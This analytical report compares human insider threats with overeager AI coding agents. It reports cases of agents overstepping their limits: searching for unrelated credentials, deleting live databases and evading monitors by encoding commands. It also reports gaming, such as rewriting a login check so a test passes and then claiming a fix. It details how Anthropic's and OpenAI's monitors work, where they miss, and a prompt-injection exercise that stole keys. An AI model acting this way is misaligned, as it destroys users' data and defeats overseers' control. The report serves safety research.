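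The employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed would have passed most of these checks. They blamed their workarounds on slow networks, slow IT support and too many passwords, not on debts or plans to leave. Some were frustrated, but with the security rules. Even real anger would be an ambiguous sign of malice. Greitzer and colleagues list disgruntlement and stress among the things that may distort a person's sense of risk and so lead to accidents, though they note that research on mood and risk-taking is inconsistent.

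Copying files is the one warning sign that well-meaning rule-breakers plainly share with thieves, and it concerns what people do rather than why they do it. Twelve participants kept working files on their own laptops because the company's remote connection was unreliable, and others used memory sticks. In a log, an employee who copies large files to a laptop to finish the afternoon's work looks much like one who is preparing to take them to a competitor. Whether software notices the copying depends on how common it is in that office, which is a general problem for anomaly detection.

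Once the software has flagged the copying, an investigator can look into the employee's circumstances, which may help show whether they were stealing or catching up on work. Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues (2023) go further in *VISTA*, a classification of insider threats, and argue for matching the remedy to the insider's motivation. This is sensible when someone can find out the motivation, but an agent has no bank account or employment history to check.

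### What the surveys count

Annual surveys consistently attribute more incidents to insiders who mean no harm than to malicious ones. The figures that security companies quote most often come from the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). Researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations for the report, and the insider-risk software company DTEX paid for it. Ponemon attributes 53% of incidents to negligent employees, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to thieves using stolen credentials.

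| Cause | Incidents a year | Cost per incident | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent employees | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insiders | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Stolen credentials | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

A negligent incident costs almost exactly as much as a malicious one, but negligent incidents happen about twice as often, so they cost more in total.

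People often misquote these numbers. Ponemon's own summary at one point gives $4.7 million as the average cost of malicious "incidents", but this must be the yearly cost, because 6.3 incidents at $742,125 each come to that amount. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* (2026) presents the 53% and 27% as shares of cost, but Ponemon gives them as shares of incidents. This makes little difference for negligence, but malicious insiders account for about 24% of the $19.5 million yearly total, not 27%. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a much higher figure for a single malicious insider incident, $4.92 million, from IBM's 2025 report on data breaches. IBM's figure is probably higher because its report covers breaches, while Ponemon includes any event that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems.

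Ponemon's 53% also doesn't measure the share of insiders who resemble overeager agents. Ponemon counts as negligent both employees who forgot to install an update and employees who ignored a policy on confidential data. It lists breaking security policies "to simplify tasks" as one sign of an organisation at risk, but its headline figures do not separate this from forgetfulness. All 354 organisations had suffered at least one material insider incident, so the survey has no data on organisations that had none or had not noticed any.

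Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) classes 8% of the more than 22,000 breaches it analysed as miscellaneous errors and 3% as misuse of privileges. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, draws on its own investigations, partners' data and public disclosures. Two years earlier the shares were 25% and 8%. Verizon now collects many more cases in bulk from extortion and espionage campaigns by outsiders, which shrinks every other category's share, so the fall does not necessarily mean that employees have become more careful or more honest. Errors outnumber misuse by roughly three to one in both years. According to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, internal actors of all kinds were behind 12% of attacks. An employee who breaks a rule to finish a job fits neither of Verizon's categories well,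 because the act is not an error and calling it misuse groups it with theft.

Verizon's best evidence on well-meaning employees concerns "shadow AI", the use of AI services that an employer has not approved. It comes from data-loss-prevention software, which inspects information leaving a company and flags what should not leave. Shadow AI is now the third most common non-malicious insider action in those records, and its share rose fourfold in a year. Employees most often submit source code. Most of them presumably want help with their work, but the software still flags the upload because it examines the data and its destination. This counts against the broad claim that controls built for malice miss well-meaning insiders, although the number of such uploads that the software fails to flag is unknown.

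The organisations in Ponemon's survey took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 the year before, and contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days. Ponemon's summary gives a single average for all causes, so it does not show whether good intentions speed up or slow down the response. The survey also estimates that two of the borrowed controls save organisations money. Tools that restrict powerful accounts, a form of least privilege, save an average of $6.1 million, and software that analyses user behaviour saves $5.1 million. DTEX has an interest in such results, and these estimates also combine every kind of insider.

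### How far the comparison with agents goes

The research on human insiders describes the circumstances of overreach well. The employees in the shadow-security study had legitimate access, but their managers judged them on their main task, and security rules got in the way of it. Developers likewise tend to judge an agent by whether it completes the task. The resulting behaviour can be similar too. An employee without a working login borrows a colleague's, and the agent in Anthropic's log went looking for other keys after it hit a login error. The renamed file extension resembles the credential that one of OpenAI's models disguised to get it past a scanner.

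Unclear rules are also a common problem, but they may matter more for agents than for people. Of the 118 employees, 62 said the company communicated poorly about security. But many of the workarounds came from people who knew the rule and found it unworkable, and Kirlappos and colleagues doubt that more awareness campaigns would help them. In the test by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code kept to its limits once the request stated them. This doesn't show that agents are more obedient than people, because Claude Code could complete every task within those limits, while some of the employees could not do their jobs without breaking the rules. A fairer comparison would give agents tasks they can't complete within the rules and count how many stop and ask.

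Some of the causes CERT lists do not apply to agents. Agents do not get tired, drink alcohol or worry about money, so remedies such as lighter workloads and employee assistance programmes would not help them. Clear procedures and automatic safeguards carry over much better. Rigid controls may even work better on agents than on people because refusals do not lower an agent's morale, though the agent may still look for a way around them.

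Employers rely on the fear of dismissal to deter staff, and it has no obvious effect on an AI agent. Losing this deterrent matters less than it first appears, because it did little to restrain well-meaning insiders. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, expected punishment had no significant effect on people's intention to break rules without malice. Kirlappos and colleagues add that where rule-breaking is widespread, a company would have to discipline more people than it could manage. Deterrence may do more against calculated theft, so its absence may matter more for scheming agents than for overeager ones.

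A more serious difference is that agents act faster than people. Insider-threat programmes for people can often detect first and investigate later because a person does limited damage in a day. An agent may finish an irreversible action before anyone responds to a flag, so a control that only raises flags may be useless against such actions, even if it flags every case.

In the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, each team developed its own habits, so a bad workaround might stay within one team. Copies of the same AI model, by contrast, are likely to respond to the same obstacle in similar ways, so an unsafe shortcut could appear across a whole company on the same day. This uniformity also helps the defender, because a developer who corrects the model or its instructions can change every copy at once, which no training course can do for a workforce.

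Investigators can also learn things about agents that they could not learn about staff. Finding out why employees broke rules took 118 long interviews, held after the fact and under a promise of anonymity. An agent's chain of thought is imperfect evidence, but a monitor that detects a plan to use somebody else's key may be able to intervene before the agent acts. Psychological tests on employees raise legal problems, which Greitzer and colleagues discuss, and nobody can put the same employee through the same frustrating situation a thousand times. A developer can do this with an agent, changing the wording of the rule each time.

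## Whether monitors recognise overreach that has no hostile intent behind it

A developer can also test a monitor on overreach that agents have already attempted and count how much it misses. Anthropic did this for auto mode, where a monitor takes over most of the user's job of approving Claude Code's actions. The monitor missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of invented attempts to steal data. The two sets of actions differ in more than motive, so this gap doesn't by itself show that controls built for malice miss well-meaning agents. Figures from OpenAI suggest that the kind of action may matter just as much as the motive.

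### What auto mode's monitor reads

This monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, judges only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code lets file reads and text searches through because they change nothing. It also lets through edits to files inside the project, since the user can review them with version control. The monitor judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launching of further agents. Many users had told Claude Code always to allow certain commands, such as any Python script. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the monitor.

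Qu and colleagues count it as overeager for an agent to read a sensitive place, such as a folder of login keys, without permission. Because file reads are exempt, the monitor can't stop an agent that does this with Claude Code's ordinary file-reading tool. It can step in only when the agent later tries to use the keys or send them somewhere.

The monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Its cautious first stage answers yes or no without written reasoning. If the answer is to block, the same model rereads the material and reasons carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic uses the slower reasoning only on the few that don't.

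Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the monitor, which they could mislead whatever the agent's motive. A scheming agent might lie and say the user had approved a deletion earlier, while an overeager or mistaken agent might say the same thing, believe it, and be just as persuasive. Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools, mainly because outsiders can plant instructions in it.

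In Anthropic's tests, the monitor did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool output, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's words therefore help the monitor recognise permission, but it can also read permission into them that the user did not give.

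Withholding tool output also makes some errors harder for the monitor to catch. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. This probably matters most for honest mistakes, because the only sign of the error may be in the output that Anthropic removes.

Disguise is less of a problem in principle, because Anthropic instructs the monitor to judge what a command will do rather than how it looks. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor judges the script's contents.

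Delegation needs a separate check. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's transcript shows the first agent's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so whatever the first agent asked for would look authorised. Auto mode therefore judges the handoff itself, while the first agent's transcript still shows that the agent, not the user, chose to delegate the work. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, but then only attaches a warning.

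### What the second stage gives up

Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions are a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. The 52 overeager actions come from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Anthropic generated the 1,000 examples of data theft, in which an agent sends sensitive data to an outside address, pushes code to an untrusted server or puts a password inside a web address. Many of these attempts are disguised.

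Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would block about 850 and the full system about 40. Users would notice the difference because auto mode calls in a human after twenty refusals in a session. Harmless work alone would reach that limit after an average of about 235 actions at the first stage's rate and about 5,000 at the full system's.

The second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first had rightly stopped. If *m*₁ is the first stage's miss rate and *r* is the share of rightly stopped actions that the second stage releases, the overall miss rate is

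*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *r*

Anthropic's figures give an *r* of about 11% for overeager actions and 4% for thefts. For harmless actions, the share released is about 95%. Careful reasoning therefore removes nearly all the false alarms, but it is almost three times as likely to reverse a correct decision about an overeager action as one about a theft. This is probably because the reasoning includes a search for signs that the user agreed, and overeager actions usually come with more of those signs than thefts do.

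That can't be the whole explanation, because the first stage, which writes no reasoning, already misses overeager actions three to four times as often as thefts. Something about the overeager actions themselves makes them harder to recognise.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that whether it is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off approvals altogether, but arguably a step backwards for someone who really does check each action. Anthropic doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

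### Seeing the danger and assuming consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user told an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change awaiting review. The agent did a force-push, which overwrites the code history on the server with the agent's own version and can destroy colleagues' work. The monitor detected the force-push but took the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it took approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

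The monitor's instructions already prohibit this. Anthropic tried rewriting them to fix the problem, but every version it tried did more harm than good. This may be because people often give agents vague instructions and are happy with most of what the agents do in response. A monitor that required explicit permission for every risky step would block a lot of work that users wanted, while one that made reasonable inferences about what users had permitted would sometimes be wrong.

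In these misses, the monitor misjudges how much the user permitted. The usual explanation, that helpful agents are hard to catch because they lack the hostile reasoning monitors are built to detect, doesn't fit here. This monitor never receives the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic tuned it specifically for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

A user's apparent consent can hide an attacker's theft as well as a helpful agent's overreach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, before the launch of auto mode. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that its classifiers judge actions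 against the user's intent, so when the user has typed the instruction there is "nothing anomalous" to catch. Auto mode's monitor usually blocks this kind of theft, but this one came with what looked like the user's consent.

### How much of the gap is due to motive

A 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions means nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from very roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be half the published figure or nearly twice as high. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between this rate and the 5.7% miss rate for thefts. If the monitor missed overeager actions at 5.7% too, nine or more misses would occur in only about one in 400 samples of 52. The first stage's 6.6% works out at about three and a half actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs.

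The 52 cases may also make the monitor look better than it is. Anthropic used them to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the monitor should read, and a system usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones. The collection also includes only actions that somebody noticed. If an agent overreached and neither the employee nor the later review caught it, the case was never included, and the monitor might miss such cases more often too.

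Even a precise gap would not measure the effect of motive, because the two collections contain different kinds of action. The thefts all send data somewhere it shouldn't go. Coding tasks rarely call for sending passwords to strangers, so the monitor can usually reject these actions with little information about what the user meant. The overeager misses include deletions, force-pushes and changes to infrastructure, which users do sometimes want. The thefts are also synthetic, unlike the overeager actions, and may follow patterns that a language model can easily spot. They aren't scheming in any strict sense either, because no agent chose them to further a hidden goal of its own or waited for a moment when they would look innocent.

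OpenAI's figures help to separate the kind of action from the motive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't reach the network. To do anything outside the sandbox, it needs approval from a second agent, called Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent because Codex's training pushes it to finish the task, so it may treat the need for approval as another obstacle.

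Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic actions that resulted from planted instructions. This gap resembles Anthropic's, but it can't come from comparing real cases with invented ones, because both sets are synthetic. However, the 99.3% covers only three types of attack: running an outsider's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues counted all their types of attack, including destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%, almost the same as for overeager actions. The added attacks were also hostile, so the drop reflects a different mix of actions, not a change in intent.

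The drop also implies that Auto-review does much worse on the added types than the average suggests. If the added types made up two-fifths of the full set, for example, Auto-review would have refused only about 77% of them.

However, Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review mostly let these attacks through because they were not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. Part of the drop may therefore come from the test counting minor deletions as dangerous. The overeager set also isn't matched to the attacks, since it mixes unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. OpenAI's figures still show that a gap as large as the one between overeager and hostile actions can appear among hostile actions alone, but they don't show that motive has no effect. A cleaner test would keep the action the same, such as deleting a particular branch, and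 vary only what led to it: a vague request, a planted instruction or a hidden goal.

Trębacz and colleagues tell readers not to rely on Auto-review to protect against scheming, because a model that hides its intent could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't look. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test for monitors, but it passed a session if it refused any one action, so a refusal that came after the damage would still count as a success.

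The sandbox can also hide well-meant damage. When Qu and colleagues asked Claude Code to tidy a folder, it deleted the only copy of a set of passwords stored there. A coding agent in a sandbox with write access to the folder could do the same without asking anyone. Auto mode has a better chance of catching this, because deletions by shell command go to the monitor even inside the project, but the monitor would still have to decide whether the request to tidy the folder allowed deleting the file.

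### Stronger tests and three blocked actions

Anthropic has since improved the monitor, mostly against attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a two-week trial in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats related to safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, this time including attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

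On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of these attacks as well, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic. The fall from 12% to 7% therefore doesn't update the 17% miss rate for real overeager actions. The August announcement gives no new result for those actions, and Anthropic was still saying after the launch that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour.

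The changes may help the monitor detect overreach when an agent has misjudged the effects of an action. The monitor now receives facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives details of the work at risk. This information helps less with the force-push in the pull request, where the monitor had already identified the danger but misjudged whether the agent had permission.

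Anthropic has largely removed the need for its monitor to judge permission in cases of data theft. Sending code or secrets outside is now on a list of actions that the monitor should never approve, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Administrators can add other actions to the list. This avoids the consent problem for anything an organisation is willing to ban outright, but few could ban every deletion. The change could therefore widen the gap between detection rates for thefts and overeager deletions in future tests, without making the monitor worse at recognising good intentions.

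Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have brought down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
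- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the entire cloud account.

After the refusal, the agent in each case found a safer way or checked with the user. Nothing in these accounts points to a hostile aim, so a monitor can recognise at least some overreach that comes from trying to finish a job. A clear limit makes this easier. In the billing case, the monitor could compare "read-only" with the role the agent chose, whereas "clean up the PR" sets hardly any limit. The cases can't show how often the monitor succeeds, because Anthropic picked them as examples of success.

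Counts of refusals don't show whether a monitor recognises overreach. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, has had at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

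Some serious overreach still happens in auto mode. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions, the agent had done something the user hadn't explicitly asked for that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share in sessions with manual approval was more than twice as high. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the 2.4% is weak evidence about ordinary use. It also isn't the monitor's miss rate, since calculating that would require knowing how many such actions the monitor had stopped.

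### What alerts leave uncounted

OpenAI has looked for overreach on a much larger scale. In March 2026, it described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. Unlike Anthropic's monitor, this one reads everything, including the agent's chain of thought and the output of its tools. It works after the fact and passes the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Over tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity.

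A monitor can detect overreach by agents that are trying to help. OpenAI found that its models could be "overly eager to work around restrictions" to achieve the user's goal, especially when the request accidentally encouraged it. Agents encoded commands to evade monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid limits, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no sign of a motive beyond the assigned task. Access to the chain of thought may help, since an agent that writes down why it is avoiding a restriction shows that it knew about the restriction, even if it planned no harm.

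Some of the behaviour the monitor found looked hostile but may not have been. After hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one agent began telling the supposed user to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. The monitor can flag such an exchange without establishing whether the cause was confusion or manipulation.

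None of this evidence gives a miss rate. OpenAI's monitor read 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, but a monitor could read every session and still fail to recognise half of the overreach. The monitor also flagged everything that employees reported on their own, but GovAI objects that employees may catch only obvious cases. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter.

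Suppose agents overreach in 1,000 sessions, obviously in 200 of them and subtly in 800. Employees report 50 of the obvious cases. The monitor catches all 200 obvious cases and a quarter of the subtle ones, or 400 in total. It has flagged every case that employees reported and 350 that they didn't, but it has missed 600. The overlap between employee reports and monitor flags gives a reliable estimate of the miss rate only if the monitor is no more likely to catch the cases employees notice than any others. That is unlikely, because both are more likely to notice a deleted database than an unnecessary look at a colleague's files.

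Overeager agents make this problem worse, because an employee who receives finished work may have no reason to ask how the agent got around an obstacle, and may approve of the shortcut. Employee reports are therefore likely to omit the cases in which overreach looked most like good service.

The same limit applies to Shah and Flynn's finding that most of the events flagged in a million coding tasks at Google DeepMind came from misinterpretation or overeagerness. They list recall, the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitor catches, as something to measure separately from coverage, but they give no figure for it in their announcement.

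By October 2026, OpenAI had built a more elaborate system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a first layer of probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity rather than its text. The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic and runs exercises in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. Like Anthropic's 52 actions, the recorded incidents include only what somebody noticed. Simulated attacks avoid this problem but may not resemble what agents really do.

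An audit can get around both problems if reviewers also read sessions that the monitor didn't flag, but they would have to read a lot of them. If reviewers picked 1,000 unflagged sessions at random and found no overreach, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Across 20 million sessions, that would allow for up to 60,000 undetected cases, compared with about 1,000 moderate alerts. Reviewers could learn more from the same effort by concentrating on sessions where overreach is more likely, such as those in which an agent deleted something or carried on after a refusal, and then weighting the results to reflect all traffic. They would still have to decide whether the user's request covered what the agent did, which is the judgement Anthropic's monitor most often gets wrong.

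## Whether least privilege stops an agent whose task needs dangerous access

A monitor has to judge whether the user agreed to an action. Least privilege can make that judgement unnecessary, because an agent can't delete a database its credentials don't give it access to, whatever it believes the user wanted.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from malice. Of the four controls that organisations now borrow from insider security, this one should therefore suit a well-meaning agent best. But as with the remote branches, permission to delete the right things usually covers the wrong ones too.

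### What a permission can name

Let A again be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, and let P be the set of actions that the system will let the agent perform. An administrator who applies least privilege makes P as small as possible without blocking the task. The room left for overreach is

P ∖ A

which means everything the system permits but the user did not authorise. If this set is empty, no overeager action can succeed, and nobody needs to know the agent's motive.

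Permissions come in bundles, so an agent with the access its task needs can usually do more than the task requires. On Unix-like systems, the right to delete a file normally comes from the folder that holds it, not from the file itself. In the clean-up test by Qu and colleagues, the right to delete the two rubbish files also covered the project files and the only copy of the passwords. An administrator could lock the password file or move it elsewhere, but only after noticing that it mattered.

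A narrower rule could name the two rubbish files and forbid every other deletion. But to write that rule, someone would first have to sort the folder, which is most of what the user wanted the agent to do. The effort may be worthwhile for a job that runs every night, such as deleting logs more than thirty days old, because one rule covers hundreds of runs, but it makes little sense for a one-off request.

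Some overreach also happens inside a file that the agent is allowed to edit. File permissions can't prevent this, because they limit which files an agent may change but not what the new code does. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code a failing test for an admin page and asked it to make the test pass. The test failed because a login check was refusing access. Claude Code rewrote the check to let everyone through, left a comment where the real check should have gone, and reported the problem as fixed.

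*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes this as a general weakness of access controls, which specify whether a kind of action is allowed, not whether a particular action matches what the user intended. None of the access-control papers among the 39 works it reviews deals with overeager agents. One of them, PORTICO, does remove some unneeded access by giving an agent a separate permission for each subtask and withdrawing it when the subtask ends. A right to delete therefore doesn't carry over to the next subtask, but the agent can still delete the wrong thing during the current one.

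### What agents do with access they don't need

OVEREAGER-BENCH, the benchmark that produced the clean-up example, gives some idea of how often agents use this leeway. Qu and colleagues published it in May 2026 after testing four coding products and six models on its 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. The scenarios cover 24 kinds of overreach, including collecting passwords, disabling safety checks and installing unwanted packages.

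Each scenario contains traps, which are specific out-of-scope actions that a program can recognise afterwards. Before accepting a scenario, Qu and colleagues checked that an agent could finish the task without setting off a trap, and that a scripted careless agent would set off more traps than a scripted cautious one. They then recorded each real agent's shell commands and built-in tool use, and compared the files before and after the run. A run counted as overeager if the agent set off at least one trap.

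In one run, a user asked Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, to deploy a service to a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent searched the shell command history, found a database password, copied it into a settings file and completed the deployment. It broke no technical limit, because somebody had left the password within its reach.

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the model they used. OpenHands, an open-source agent that Qu and colleagues classify as asking before it continues, overreached in 0.2–4.5%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, so doing less work doesn't explain its low rate.

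Qu and colleagues switched off interactive confirmation in every product, including OpenHands, so their results don't show that asking the user works. In one OpenHands run, the agent deleted a file marked "do not delete" without stopping to ask. Something other than asking the user must explain most of the difference between products, perhaps the standing instructions that each product gives its model or how it decides that a job is finished.

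Because the permission gates were off, the figures measure what agents attempt when nothing blocks them. In ordinary use, a user or monitor might refuse many of these attempts. The agents also had unrestricted access within their test containers, and Codex ran without its usual sandbox. The benchmark therefore shows why an agent needs narrow access, but it doesn't measure how much overreach narrow access prevents.

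Stating limits in the request is a weaker substitute for enforcing them than the best-known result suggests. In that result, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed the statement of scope, using Claude Code running GLM-4.6 on 76 hand-picked pairs of requests. With two other models, it rose from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%. They regard these large effects as an upper bound because they chose scenarios where the wording was likely to matter.

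In the full set of 500, which varied the wording, files, distractions and traps, stating the limits made little difference. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of runs when the request gave no limits and in 11.8% when it specified what was out of bounds, a difference that could easily be chance. A clear instruction can help a great deal in some situations, but it did not reliably stop an agent with access to everything from overreaching.

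The automatic scoring probably inflates the rates a little. Two people reviewed 50 runs, and by their combined judgement 19 were overeager, while the program had flagged 25. All six disputed runs involved the same kind of trap, acting on a file that may have changed since the agent checked it. In a repeat of the experiment, this kind accounted for between an eighth and a fifth of the overeager runs in the three permissive products. The reviewers found no overreach that the program had missed, but they could see which runs it had flagged as they worked, which may have influenced them.

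### A test designed to provoke overreach

An average over fixed scenarios can hide an agent's weak points. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for these in *SNARE*. They sorted 1,000 scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overreach and by how the text expressed permission, from explicit consent to explicit refusal. They then ran each pairing of a product with a model 500 times, using the results so far to help choose the next scenarios.

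For each group, the program counts the runs that triggered overreach, *h*, and those that did not, *m*. It then draws a random estimate of the group's true rate from a Beta(1 + *h*, 1 + *m*) distribution and favours the groups with the highest estimates. The estimates average 7/12, or 58%, for a group with overreach in 6 of 10 runs, and 2/12, or 17%, for a group with overreach in 1 of 10. The program usually picks the first group but occasionally tries the second, in case its low count was bad luck. Every kind of overreach receives at least 15 runs, which uses 360 of the 500 and leaves 140 for the groups that trigger overreach most often.

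SNARE also puts pressure on the agent by adding one or two nudges to each scenario, such as an urgent deadline, a note that the request comes from the chief technology officer, or tempting files containing old passwords. Of 10,000 runs, 19.51% were overeager. Qu and colleagues call this an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can provoke the behaviour, and warn that ordinary work would produce less of it.

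The two benchmarks disagree sharply about OpenHands.

| Product | OVEREAGER-BENCH, range over three models | SNARE, average over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 36.2% |

Much of the reversal may come from the scoring. SNARE counts a run as overeager if a trap goes off or if the agent adds or removes any file not provided for in its rules, even if the user would have welcomed the change. An agent could fail just for leaving its working notes in the folder. One of the nudges, "Feel free to clean up anything else", arguably widens what the user has authorised, yet the traps stay the same. Six of the 26 scenarios that provoked overreach most reliably across products came from the groups whose text gives explicit permission.

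The adaptive sampling seems to have mattered less than its name suggests, since agents set off traps about as often in later rounds as in earlier ones. The wider definition and the added pressure are more likely reasons for the higher rate.

In both benchmarks, the product around a model still matters more than the model, and SNARE attributes 56% of the explained variation to the product. That is useful for choosing an agent, though the table gives little help in deciding which one. In SNARE's leading example, agents in all four products were asked to migrate an old database, and they opened a settings file that held live passwords and copied them into their output. The task never needed those passwords, so keeping them out of the folder would have prevented the leak in every product without hindering the work.

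### Two lost databases

The most famous losses are also of this kind. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's AI agent. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

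The first-hand account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, mainly blames the database setup. Development and live use shared a single database, which SaaStr had not realised, so an agent that could experiment could also destroy customer data. The agent did so after some queries came back empty. SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to respect the freeze, but it had write access to the database throughout.

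Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that this was a failure of access. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), he said the deletion "should never be possible" and promised to separate the development and production databases. New applications now get one database for development and another for production, and by default the agent can reach only the development one. With that default, the same mistake would have deleted test data instead of production data.

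However, separation doesn't enforce a freeze. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce one either. An enforced freeze would remove the agent's write access until the freeze ended, applying least privilege to when the agent has access.

SaaStr recovered its data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, which the agent had said was impossible. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described the feature. SaaStr says the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation, so it was able to delete a database without being able to look up how to restore one. In this case, having less access than the job required made matters worse.

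PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent from the coding company Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent lacked the authority to do this, so it searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

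Somebody at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Railway's interface carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what the agent had assumed, but if it is right, the agent made an honest mistake about the volume and also overreached in searching for a key.

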